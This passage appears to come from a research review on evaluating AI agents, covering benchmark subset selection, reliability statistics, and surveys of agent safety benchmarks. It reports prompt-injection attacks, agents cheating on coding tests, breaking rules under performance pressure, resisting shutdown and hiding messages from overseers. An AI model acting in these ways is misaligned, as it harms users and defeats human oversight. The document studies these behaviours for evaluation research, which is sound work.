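The ten-game set also accounted for 80% of the variance in log scores across all 57 games, because many of the games reward similar skills. The most closely correlated pair was *Alien* and *Ms. Pacman*, which have very similar rules and differ mainly in their graphics.

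The five games poorly predicted scores in "hard exploration" games, where many algorithms do no better than random play. Scores in *Skiing* tended to fall as scores in *Alien* rose. Aitchison and colleagues recommend running such games separately if they matter to the researcher. They also prove that no score based on a subset can reflect every improvement, because two algorithms can do equally well in all the chosen games and differ in one that was left out.

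They also checked the method by using the five games to estimate the medians of four algorithms from a later paper. The estimates were too low for all four, by 19% on average, perhaps because that paper used different game settings. They still ranked the algorithms correctly except for swapping two, which had true medians of 109 and 129 and estimates of 96 and 95.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though more than three quarters of the possible scores were missing. Two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation on benchmarks that the models shared. Scores on five benchmarks predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points. For newly released models, predictions from five known scores and older data had a median error of 4.8 points.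 Zeng and Papailiopoulos stress that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running to see where a model fails.

### Why rankings are easier to predict than scores

Agents built on language models don't need training for each benchmark, but running them is still expensive. Ndzomga put the median cost of testing one agent on the selected benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at roughly $800. In SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix software bugs, the cost of a task ranged from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and scaffold. Most of these results come from one attempt per task, so repeating them to measure chance variation would multiply the cost.

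Ndzomga used past results from eight benchmarks, with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, to test how well a subset of tasks predicts the full result. One measure was for scores:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. Predicting the average score for every agent gives 0, and worse predictions give a negative number. The main measure for rankings was Spearman's ρ, the correlation between the agents' positions in the predicted and actual orders. It is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

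Suppose three agents score 20, 40 and 60 on the full benchmark, and a small set of tasks predicts scores of 40, 60 and 80. Each prediction is 20 points too high, so R² is 1 − 1,200/800, or −0.5. But the predictions rank the agents correctly, so the rank correlation ρ is 1.

Real agents showed a similar pattern. Ndzomga divided them into one group used to choose tasks and another used to check the result. With the best selection method for each benchmark, ρ stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 however the agents were divided. R² was 0.90 when one agent at a time was left out of the first group, but 0.65 when all agents with a particular scaffold were left out. Choosing the best method after seeing the results inflates both measures. Averaged over the methods, ρ was 0.85 to 0.91 and R² was 0.46 to 0.74.

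Rankings are more reliable than scores because a subset of tasks that is easier for every agent raises their scores but leaves their order unchanged. Hardy and colleagues estimated that, on their statistical scale, the variance in difficulty between tasks in the same benchmark was 5.8, compared with 0.6 for lasting differences between models.

For the same reason, a reliable ranking can come with unreliable scores. Hardy and colleagues found that for several benchmarks, adding tasks made the ranking more reliable, but the reliability of the scores stayed near zero.

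### Tasks of middling difficulty

Ndzomga proposed keeping the tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. To see why, suppose 100 agents each try a task once. If 50 succeed, the task separates each of them from each of the 50 that failed, which is 2,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs. If 99 succeed, it separates only 99 pairs, and if all succeed, it separates none.

The number of pairs of agents a task separates is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that solve it. Ndzomga takes the same expression from item response theory, the statistics behind many educational tests, where it measures how much information a question gives about a person's ability. Rutherford and colleagues used it as a learnability score to choose training levels, but their p was the success rate of a single agent.

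The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks. The table gives the average ρ between the ranking from the remaining tasks and the full ranking, and compares it with the ρ for random sets of about the same size.

| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | ρ, middling tasks | ρ, average random set | ρ, worst random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
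| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 82 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software bugs) | 50 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | 95 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

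In the first four benchmarks, an average random set did almost as well, so the rule mainly protected against an unlucky draw. Choosing the hardest tasks was much worse, with an average ρ of 0.64 across all eight benchmarks, because tasks that nearly every agent fails can't be used to rank agents.

The rule needs enough tasks of middling difficulty, and the eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only four. It also needs results from at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and preferably about fifteen. A big jump in agents' ability can make the chosen tasks too easy, so someone has to rerun the full benchmark periodically.

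Other evidence suggests that careful selection within a balanced set may add little. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 models on 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork. To make a shorter version, they searched for the five tasks in each aspect that best reproduced the full score. When they chose the 40 tasks using half of the model configurations and checked them on the other half, the tasks put about 94.5% of pairs in the right order, compared with 94% for random sets with the same balance. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which simple random sampling was a strong competitor, particularly for systems not in the original data.

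The number of tasks needed to stand in for a benchmark depends on how much its tasks differ. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran 16 combinations of models and scaffolds on 54 benchmarks, at a cost of over $300,000. Three representative tasks per benchmark reproduced its ranking of the combinations with an average ρ of 0.92. The figure was 0.99 for WideSearch, whose tasks test similar abilities, but 0.75 for CyberGym, a more varied computer-security benchmark. These figures may be somewhat optimistic as a guide to new agents, because with only 16 combinations to rank and many possible sets of three tasks, some sets will match the ranking partly by luck.

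### More tasks or more benchmarks

A subset can do no better than reproduce the ranking from its own benchmark, and that ranking may not hold elsewhere. The formula from Hardy and colleagues in the first section left out scaffolds. With them included, the reliability of a ranking of models is

S / (S + B/b + A/a + C/(a·b) + T/(b·t) + E/(a·b·t))

where a is the number of scaffolds, b the number of benchmarks and t the number of tasks per benchmark. The letters on top of the fractions are variances. They come from fitting a statistical model to 29,923 agent runs on nine benchmarks.

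| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| S: lasting differences between models | 0.608 |
| B: some models suit some benchmarks | 0.270 |
| A: some models suit some scaffolds | 0.130 |
| C: some models suit some pairings of benchmark and scaffold | 0.303 |
| T: some models suit some tasks | 0.774 |
| E: everything else, including chance | 3.290 |

Chance is by far the largest source of variance, but its term has the largest divisor, so it shrinks quickly as tasks are added. The terms without t don't shrink. Putting the variances into the formula gives the following results.

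| Test design | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 benchmark, 90 tasks, 1 scaffold | 90 | 0.45 |
| 1 benchmark, 900 tasks, 1 scaffold | 900 | 0.46 |
| 9 benchmarks, 10 tasks each, 1 scaffold | 90 | 0.72 |
| 9 benchmarks, 5 tasks each, 2 scaffolds | 90 | 0.79 |
| 9 benchmarks, unlimited tasks, 1 scaffold | unlimited | 0.76 |

Using ten times as many tasks from one benchmark adds 0.01, while spreading the original 90 tasks over nine benchmarks adds 0.27. Using a second scaffold on half as many tasks does better than any number of tasks with one scaffold. The increase from the first row to the third is similar to the rise from 0.44 to 0.75 that Hardy and colleagues projected for their own designs.

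A separate analysis of each benchmark used the two or three scaffolds it had. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised reliability most in τ-bench Airline, by 0.097, and in Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Reliability is much higher, from 0.94 to 0.99 within single benchmarks, if the aim is to rank complete agents, each with its own scaffold. A buyer comparing finished products therefore needs fewer scaffolds than a researcher comparing the models inside them.

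Running a few tasks from each of many benchmarks can also save money. The full set of results cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would give a reliability of 0.71 for about $8,100. When they repeatedly drew 15 random tasks per benchmark, the resulting rankings correlated with the full ranking at an average ρ of 0.93, and the top model was the same as in the full ranking in 83% of draws.

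The choice of benchmarks still matters. Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard reduced the estimated reliability more than leaving out any other benchmark, because it was especially good at distinguishing between models. Hardy and colleagues also point out that a ranking can be reliable but measure the wrong thing. If all nine benchmarks reward speed more than users value it, adding tasks or scaffolds won't correct that.

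### Rare harmful acts

This evidence supports using variety to rank models by capability, but it doesn't bound how often an agent does something rare and harmful. In the reliability formula, S measures how much models differ. If every model leaks confidential data once in 1,000 tasks, S is zero for leaking. No combination of tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds can then rank the models reliably, but a company installing one would still want to know how often it leaks data.

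Choosing tasks by difficulty makes such failures harder to find. If agents handle a task safely 99.9% of the time, the variance in outcomes, p(1 − p), is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a task they handle safely half the time. The first task is almost useless for ranking agents, so a rule that keeps only tasks of medium difficulty would remove it.

Fewer tasks also mean fewer chances to see a rare failure. The seven benchmarks in the table of middling tasks have 1,006 tasks in total, and the rule keeps 373 of them. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something harmful in each task. The chance that it does no harm is 37% over all 1,006 tasks and 69% over the 373. Either set could be less likely to reveal the harm than these figures suggest, because an agent fixing a bug or solving a contest problem may have no opportunity to cause it.

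The teamwork benchmark shows how safety tests can drop out of a set designed for ranking. In some of its tasks, a scripted teammate repeatedly pushes the agent to take a dangerous shortcut. In others, a teammate falsifies a result and asks the agent to go along with it. Wu and colleagues found 28 tasks that at least 95% of the model configurations passed, and 26 were of these two kinds. They list such tasks as candidates for replacement because they help little in ranking the models. But a developer who changes a model's training needs to know if it starts to fail one of them. Passing them also didn't guarantee safe behaviour in other situations. In larger teams, where several teammates applied pressure, models that had done well against one difficult teammate approved unsafe actions more often.

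A tester also cannot assume that capability results will predict safety results. Shi and colleagues picked benchmarks one at a time to find those whose rankings the others did not already reproduce. After 12 picks, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of those chosen. StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, added independent information even though it was among the easiest benchmarks for the models they tested.

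A tester could instead apply the rule to misbehaviour and keep situations in which 30% to 70% of earlier agents acted badly. These might rank agents well by how readily they give in to strong temptation. GPT-5's cheating rate of 54% on contradictory coding tests is in the useful range. But such a rate, like those from Bloom, is weak evidence about ordinary use. Two agents with the same rate could also misbehave at very different rates when temptation is weak, as it more often is in use.

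## What agent safety benchmarks cover

Developers have built dozens of safety benchmarks for agents, so a tester could assemble a small, varied set from these instead of writing new environments. The set's variety depends on what the benchmarks contain. Li, Fung and colleagues compared 40 of them in a survey, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (May 2026).

### Three test environments

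AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out a harmful request from its own user. It has 110 basic tasks in areas such as fraud, cybercrime and disinformation, and each requires two to eight of the benchmark's 104 made-up tools. A grader checks the agent's actions against a human-written rubric for each task. A similar test for the email assistant would have a user ask it to write and send phishing emails.

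AgentDojo tests whether an agent working for an honest user resists *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in data the agent will read. For example, an email assistant might receive a message with a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, and 629 attack cases. A program checks the final state of the environment to see whether the attack worked, and also checks whether the agent finished the user's task.

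ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent will break an ethical or legal rule under pressure from a performance target, with no attacker involved. It has 40 workplace scenarios, in which the agent has a real command line. Each scenario has two versions. In one, the agent is explicitly told to achieve the result, and in the other, the only pressure comes from the target. A panel of AI judges rates how serious each violation is. Some models behaved worse when the target was the only pressure.

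The first scores published for such benchmarks are now mostly of historical interest. In InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark, 24% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4, and 47% did when they were worded more strongly. In 2026, Li and colleagues ran 50 of the stronger attacks on each of twelve newer models, and ten of the models resisted all 50.

### How the survey sorted the benchmarks

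Li and colleagues searched four academic databases between January and March 2026, followed citations and checked the proceedings of five conferences. They included a benchmark if it let agents act, explicitly measured safety and gave enough detail for others to reproduce it. The 40 that qualified date from April 2023 to March 2026, and 17 had passed peer review.

The survey's first author read each paper and decided which of ten risks the benchmark mainly tested. Three language models then checked these decisions and suggested no change to 99.1% of them. According to the survey, this is weaker than having a second person code the benchmarks independently, because the models could see the original decisions. The counts are good enough to show broad patterns, but some borderline benchmarks could belong under a different risk.

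| Risk | Example | Benchmarks mainly about it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The agent commits fraud for its user | 4 |
| Prompt injection | It obeys an instruction hidden in a web page | 5 |
| Tool misuse | It sends money to the wrong account | 5 |
| Goal misalignment | It breaks a rule to reach a target | 4 |
| Multiple agents | Agents collude to fix prices | 9 |
| Memory | False notes in its memory change its later actions | 7 |
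| Surroundings | A household robot creates a hazard | 3 |
| Autonomy and control | It resists being shut down | 6 |
| Privacy | It puts confidential data in an email | 6 |
| Robustness | It is safe under one wording but not an equivalent one | 0 |

The numbers add up to 49 because some benchmarks have two main risks. The survey also coded six choices in how each benchmark works.

| Design choice | Number of benchmarks |
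|---|---|
| Source of the pressure to misbehave | Data or surroundings 13, other agents 9, task or incentives 8, the agent's own tendencies 6, user 4 |
| Realism | Sandboxed 34, containerized 4, live 1, tools imitated by a language model 1 |
| Tools | Limited set 26, open set 7, autonomous planning with memory 6, text only 1 |
| Scoring | Fixed rules 28, language-model judge 7, both 4, human-written rubrics 1 |
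| What the score describes | Single actions 16, patterns across scenarios 11, outcomes 10, underlying dispositions 3 |
| Usefulness | Safety alone 24, usefulness reported separately 12, combined score 3, excessive refusal 1 |

Here, a "sandboxed" benchmark gives the agent an isolated and usually simplified set of tools, a containerized one runs real software in isolation, and a live one uses real websites or services. The 24 benchmarks that measure only safety can't distinguish a careful agent from one that refuses everything or is too incompetent to do harm.

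### Many benchmarks, one kind of test

Seven benchmarks cover memory, six of them exclusively. In all six, an attacker plants something in a sandbox, and the score depends on whether a particular bad action follows. None tests what happens when an agent runs out of space for its history and loses a safety instruction while summarising it. The survey links this problem to an incident in February 2026, when an agent that was supposed to confirm before acting began deleting its user's inbox.

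The nine multi-agent benchmarks are also all sandboxed and give the agents only limited tools. Their subjects range from price-fixing to leaked medical data, but an agent that behaves well only in simplified environments could pass them all.

We can measure the benchmarks' narrowness by counting the combinations they cover, as Kuhn and colleagues do for software tests. The survey classifies the 40 benchmarks by five sources of pressure and four levels of realism, which makes 20 possible pairs. The benchmarks cover only nine of these. For example, none tests an agent's own tendencies, or several agents together, outside a sandbox.

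A benchmark can have many test cases and still cover few kinds of failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) sorts 487 public records of agent incidents, attacks and research demonstrations into twelve categories by where the problem arose. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases fall into three of those categories, and every case involves an attacker. The registry includes 92 safety failures with no attacker, a kind of failure that a test set made only of attacks leaves out. The records don't show how common each kind of failure is in use.

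Li and colleagues also argue that less realistic tests make agents look safer. In OpenAgentSafety, which uses working tools in containers, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks where safety was at risk. In ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. This comparison is weak evidence because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, agents and scoring. Running the same tasks at two levels of realism would be a much better test.

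The survey's zero for robustness depends partly on how the term is defined. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists AgentDojo as a robustness benchmark because it measures resistance to attacks, and *AgentRobustBench* tests whether agents still call the right tool when requests are noisy. The survey's definition is narrower and covers whether an agent stays safe when a request is reworded without changing its meaning, and whether early mistakes grow into harmful ones. For someone with only a few test environments, this is the most important gap because it concerns how far a result applies to situations very close to the tested one.

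An agent can pass a case on one run and fail it on another. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) counted a case as failed if any of several runs failed, and found more failures in every model as the number of runs grew. More runs can never lower this count, but the increase shows that single runs had missed weaknesses. Overall rates can still be steady across runs. When *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 cases three times with one agent, the number of successful attacks varied by at most one in 27 of 30 risk categories.

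### Whether the benchmarks agree

Li and colleagues compared twelve models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench to see whether one benchmark could replace another. The table shows how often five of the models behaved unsafely, by each benchmark's own measure.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
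| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ODCV-Bench and tied for the worst on AgentDojo. Llama 4 Maverick was by far the most vulnerable on InjecAgent but had the second-best score on ODCV-Bench.

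The survey summarises the agreement with *Kendall's W*. To calculate it, rank the n models on each of m benchmarks and add up each model's ranks. If the benchmarks agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones. If they don't, the totals are similar. Let D be the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. Without ties,

W = 12·D / (m²·(n³ − n))

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if all the totals are equal. Random rankings on m benchmarks have an expected W of 1/m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks, rather than 0, because some models get better totals by luck. The average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is (m·W − 1)/(m − 1).

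The survey reports a W of 0.10, which corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2. This is slightly less agreement than expected by chance (W = 0.25), but the difference could easily be due to luck (p = 0.94). The published scores are rounded, and if tied models share a rank, they give a W of about 0.19, which is still below the chance level.

It is less clear how much this proves. Llama 4 Maverick had no AgentHarm result, so W covers only eleven models. With so few, W is statistically significant only above about 0.46, so the check could easily miss weak agreement. AgentHarm had 50 tasks per model, and five models scored 4% or 6%, a difference of one task. On InjecAgent, ten of the eleven models scored zero and Grok 4.20 failed one case in 50, so that benchmark could hardly rank them. Without InjecAgent, W stays at about 0.19, below the 0.33 expected by chance for three benchmarks.

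AgentDojo's scores call for more caution. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for every attack there and for none in InjecAgent, which tests the same risk. Differences between the attacks could explain this. Li and colleagues believe the vulnerability is real, because the models ranked similarly in four of AgentDojo's work settings. But a scoring error that affected every setting, such as a reversed scale, would also produce consistent rankings. Nothing in the survey shows that this happened. If it did, the corrected W would be about 0.56, which is significant, so the original transcripts are worth checking before anyone relies on the result.

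*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later study, supports the main conclusion with more models. It compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in recorded runs. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm but the second most vulnerable on InjecAgent. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, since a failed attempt to do harm counts as safe.

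Wang and colleagues also show that correlations from small groups of models can mislead. Among their first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognising harmless runs in R-Judge (correlation −0.64). Across all 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Because these benchmarks disagree, a buyer worried about prompt injection shouldn't choose a model by its AgentHarm score. Refusing a criminal request and ignoring a hidden instruction are different skills, so the benchmarks can disagree without any of them being wrong. The disagreement doesn't settle whether models have some general tendency to behave well, which would take a wider range of tests to detect.

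### Newer benchmarks

Several benchmarks outside the survey fill some of the gaps. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts attacks into everyday tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. In one case, false product information led an agent to order something containing an allergen, although it had information about the user's allergy. The attacks arrive by five routes: the user's request, the surroundings, the agent's memory, the results of its tools and its governing instructions. Across 750 tasks, the attacks' average success rate was between 25% and 60% for each of seven agents.

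Those averages give all five routes equal weight. Attacks through tool results or governing instructions succeeded more than 80% of the time against several models, while attacks hidden in the surroundings worked much less often. Few real attackers can rewrite an agent's instructions, so the average success rate in real use could be far lower. The benchmark covers more routes than AgentHarm, but it is still simulated, and every test involves an attack.

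*BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on working websites, an Android emulator and robot simulators, with no attackers. It rewrites ordinary tasks so that carrying them out could cause harm, and scores safety and success together in 1,312 tasks. Safety scores alone can mislead. On the phone tasks, an older GPT-4 model was safe in 79% of tasks, but in 60% of all tasks it was safe and failed to do what the user wanted. As a planner for a household robot, GPT-5 completed 66% of its tasks, but most of those runs were unsafe. No agent completed more than 35.2% of its tasks safely.

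*AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of five models and four scaffolds on the same 328 cases, all sandboxed attacks on office work. Of the 6,560 runs, 68% were unsafe, and 97% of the unsafe runs still completed the task. In about 19% of those completed but unsafe runs, the evidence of unsafe behaviour appeared only in steps other than the delivered result, so a user who checked only the finished document could have missed it.

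The tests also covered the same kind of harm in different forms. Attackers who tried to gain unauthorised access with instructions disguised as ordinary content succeeded every time through an add-on "skill" and 47% of the time through an outside tool service. These rates exclude runs with no sign that the agent had encountered the attack. The skill and tool-service cases involved different tasks, which could explain part of the gap.

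Zhou and colleagues compared 32 groups of cases that shared a task, a strategy and a harm but used different routes. Success rates within a group differed by 41 percentage points on average. Nearly every comparison had only one run per route, so this average means that the results differed in about 41% of comparisons. Two independent runs, each with a 68% chance of failing, would differ 44% of the time by chance alone. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the route.

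Other recent projects use tests that are closer to real use. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) runs 580 scenarios on software frameworks that companies use to build agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilds publicly reported incidents as experiments, with matched controls to check whether the suspected cause contributed to the harm.

### What a benchmark misses in its own environments

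Even with the same tools and setting, a benchmark can leave out many unsafe situations. Chen and colleagues measured this in four steps:

1. Write a safety rule for each case in the benchmark, then keep a short list of rules that makes the agent pass all of them.
2. Have a language model invent sequences of tool calls that could go wrong, and turn them into new cases.
3. Run the agent on the new cases with the rules in its instructions.
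4. Count the share of cases in which it still behaves unsafely.

If a benchmark covered every kind of unsafe situation, its rules should also prevent failures in new cases. Across 12 environments from three benchmarks, agents still acted unsafely in more than 20% of new cases overall, though the share varied widely. Stronger models did better. In five environments from one benchmark, GPT-5 acted unsafely in 7% to 13% of new cases, and Qwen3-32B in 28% to 46%.

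The new cases were designed to provoke failures, so these are not failure rates in ordinary use. The model that judged safety was right only 91.5% of the time, so some of GPT-5's apparent failures could be the judge's mistakes. A stronger model may also simply be better at applying a rule to a new case, so the measure may depend on the agent as well as the benchmark.

### A common suite

In their survey, Li and colleagues propose that the field agree on a common suite of 8 to 10 benchmarks covering all the risk categories. This is the closest existing proposal to a small, diverse test set for agent safety. They don't name the benchmarks or say how to choose them.

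By the survey's coding, six benchmarks would be enough to cover the nine risks other than robustness, but at least five of the six would be sandboxed. Nine benchmarks could cover those risks and also all nine existing combinations of pressure and realism. The table gives one such set of nine.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Source of pressure | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Harmful requests | User | Sandboxed |
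| Agent Security Bench | Injected instructions and corrupted memory | Data | Sandboxed |
| AgentLeak | Private data leaking between agents | Other agents | Sandboxed |
| SafeAgentBench | Hazards in household tasks | Task | Sandboxed |
| Shutdown Resistance | Interference with being shut down | Own tendencies | Sandboxed |
| ToolEmu | Harmful mistakes with tools | Task | Imitated tools |
| AgentDojo | Instructions hidden in work data | Data | Containerized |
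| ODCV-Bench | Breaking rules to reach a target | Incentives | Containerized |
| WASP | Instructions hidden in web pages | Data | Live |

This set is probably much more varied than nine randomly chosen benchmarks, but it still covers most risks with only one kind of test. It would need new tests for robustness and for the 11 missing pairs. BeSafe-Bench or a set of rebuilt incidents might be better than some of the older entries, and a tester could reword a sample of cases from every benchmark to check whether the results hold.

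*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises the concern that models may have trained on public benchmark data and could recognise the questions. To reduce this risk, a public suite could keep the same types of environment but regularly replace the individual levels, though this would make scores from different years harder to compare.

Reducing the results to a single number would also lose much of the benefit of variety. Across the four unsafe rates in the survey's comparison, Qwen 3.5 Plus has the lowest average at 22.5%, compared with 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Without AgentDojo, Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest average at 6%, and Qwen 3.5 Plus is fifth at 13%. A company whose assistant reads email from strangers should give a lot of weight to the AgentDojo result, while one whose agent sees only its own staff's files may have more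 reason to look at ODCV-Bench.

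## Whether behaviour in one environment predicts behaviour in another

When a company gives one benchmark the most weight, it assumes that the result will carry over to its own office. The poor agreement between safety benchmarks is a reason to doubt this, but there is evidence that models that behave well in one kind of situation tend to behave well in others.

### A general factor

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, such as honesty about mistakes and acceptance of being shut down. It used 904 scenarios, many of which put the model under pressure over several messages. In one, the model points out that a business plan doesn't add up, and the user answers that they have been through a startup accelerator. The model scores higher if it sticks to its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 judged every transcript on a scale from 1 to 5.

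Petrova and Burden looked for the weighted sum of 37 behaviour scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum accounted for 60.2% of the variance, and the next best, independent of the first, for only 7.8%. Correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive in 95% of cases and averaged 0.54. Petrova and Burden compare the first sum, a general alignment factor, to general intelligence in people, and suggest that future tests could use a few well-chosen behaviours to stand in for the rest.

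How well would that work? Suppose, for simplicity, that every pair of behaviours has the same correlation r. The average score on k behaviours then predicts this share of the variance between models on any other behaviour:

k·r² / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

When r is 0.54, testing one behaviour predicts 29% of the variance in an untested behaviour, testing five predicts 46%, and testing 36 predicts 53%. Five are therefore almost as good as 36, which supports the suggestion to choose only a few. But adding more behaviours can never raise the share above 54%, because the rest of the variance is specific to the untested behaviour.

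Self-preservation is the clearest exception. Its correlation with the general factor was −0.11, compared with 0.96 for strategic deception. Petrova and Burden suggest that self-preservation may conflict with good behaviour in general, but with only 24 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.4 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that a model's general score barely predicts self-preservation, one of the behaviours that testers worry about most.

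The factor is also less certain than the 60.2% figure suggests. There were fewer models than behaviours, so Petrova and Burden could not run the standard checks on whether the sample was adequate, and they call for a larger one. The 24 models came from only nine companies, and models from the same company are often alike. For example, Mistral's three models took the last three places. Developers may also train for many good behaviours at once, which would make the scores rise together even if the behaviours had nothing else in common.

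Using a single judge could have the same effect, if its overall impression of a model influenced every score. When people scored 50 of the transcripts, their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.84, but they and the judge rarely agreed on which of the listed faults a transcript showed. The factor probably also partly reflects capability, since it correlated at 0.72 with a general capability index across the 19 models that had a score on that index.

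Even a perfectly reliable factor would not bound any one model's behaviour because, like a ranking, it only describes how models differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, 4.66, but still failed 10% of the scenarios. It averaged 4.88 on safety but only 4.03 on robustness to attacks such as jailbreaks.

### One model in eleven environments

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied what makes a model more or less likely to misbehave. They built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. They varied 12 factors, including whether the model had been given a goal, whether that goal conflicted with the company's, whether anyone would check its work, and how much irrelevant material surrounded the task. They collected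 628,653 runs from 23 models.

For each run, a program drew the value of every factor at random, independently of the others. Runs with a goal conflict therefore had the same mix of other factors, on average, as runs without one, so a difference in misbehaviour between the two groups could be put down to the conflict. The team fitted the results with

P(misbehaviour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂)))

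where b is a baseline and each c is the effect of one factor's value. The effects are easiest to read as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and a factor with an effect of c multiplies the odds by exp(c). An odds ratio of 2 raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, a rate of 33% to 50%, and a rate of 96% to 98%.

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, adding a goal conflict, telling it to avoid misaligned behaviour, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. Giving a goal or adding a conflict raised misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect, which is good evidence that the direction of these effects carries over between models and environments. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had little effect.

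Other effects depended on who made the model. Increasing the amount of irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and made almost no difference to Google's. A tester who had studied only one company's models could easily have mistaken that company's pattern for a general rule.

The baselines varied most of all. The table shows how often five of the models misbehaved in four of the environments.

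| Model | Handling a company's email | Sending an email against a purchase | Reviewing copies of itself for cheating | Summarising security decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 59% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 22% | 63% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 0% | 100% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 89% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

GPT-5 did not misbehave in any of 5,309 runs across ten environments. If those runs had been random draws from real use, they would have implied a failure rate below 0.06%. In the eleventh environment, where it had to flag a wrong automated decision, it failed to do so in 30% of runs.

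Behaviour can differ widely even between similar environments. Three of the environments used the same basic scenario, an email assistant at a company. Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of runs in one of them, but in the other two, which tested whether it would leak information, it did so in only one of 2,944 runs.

Some of these failures may be innocent. Järviniemi and colleagues think models were sometimes confused about the task when they reviewed transcripts or summarised security decisions. In the purchase environment, recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. Whatever the cause, the rate in one environment is a poor basis for predicting the rate in another.

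A tester can carry an odds ratio from one environment to another more safely than a rate. If a goal conflict doubles the odds of misbehaviour everywhere, it adds about one percentage point where the baseline is 1% and about 17 points where it is 33%. The tester still has to measure the baseline in each new environment.

The formula also assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the others are. To test this, the team ran some configurations 30 times each, for a few pairs of model and environment. A version of the formula with extra details of each scenario explained, on average, about half as much as the exact configuration could. Much of the rest could come from combinations of factors, or from details the formula leaves out, such as which transcripts the model had to review. Covering arrays rely on failures depending on only a few factors at a time. The results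 suggest that looking at single factors is not enough, but they don't show whether looking at pairs of factors would be.

### Tuning an environment until it fails

The models usually didn't misbehave in the first versions of these environments, so the team changed the environments until some models did. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this common practice can lead to circular conclusions.

Suppose a tester writes 30 versions of a scenario in which an agent faces replacement, and the agent misbehaves often in only one. That version's high rate is probably due partly to luck and partly to accidents of wording. If the tester chooses it for its extreme result, almost any change to it would tend to lower the rate. The rate could therefore fall when the tester removes the threat of replacement, even if the threat had no effect, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the agent was protecting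 itself.

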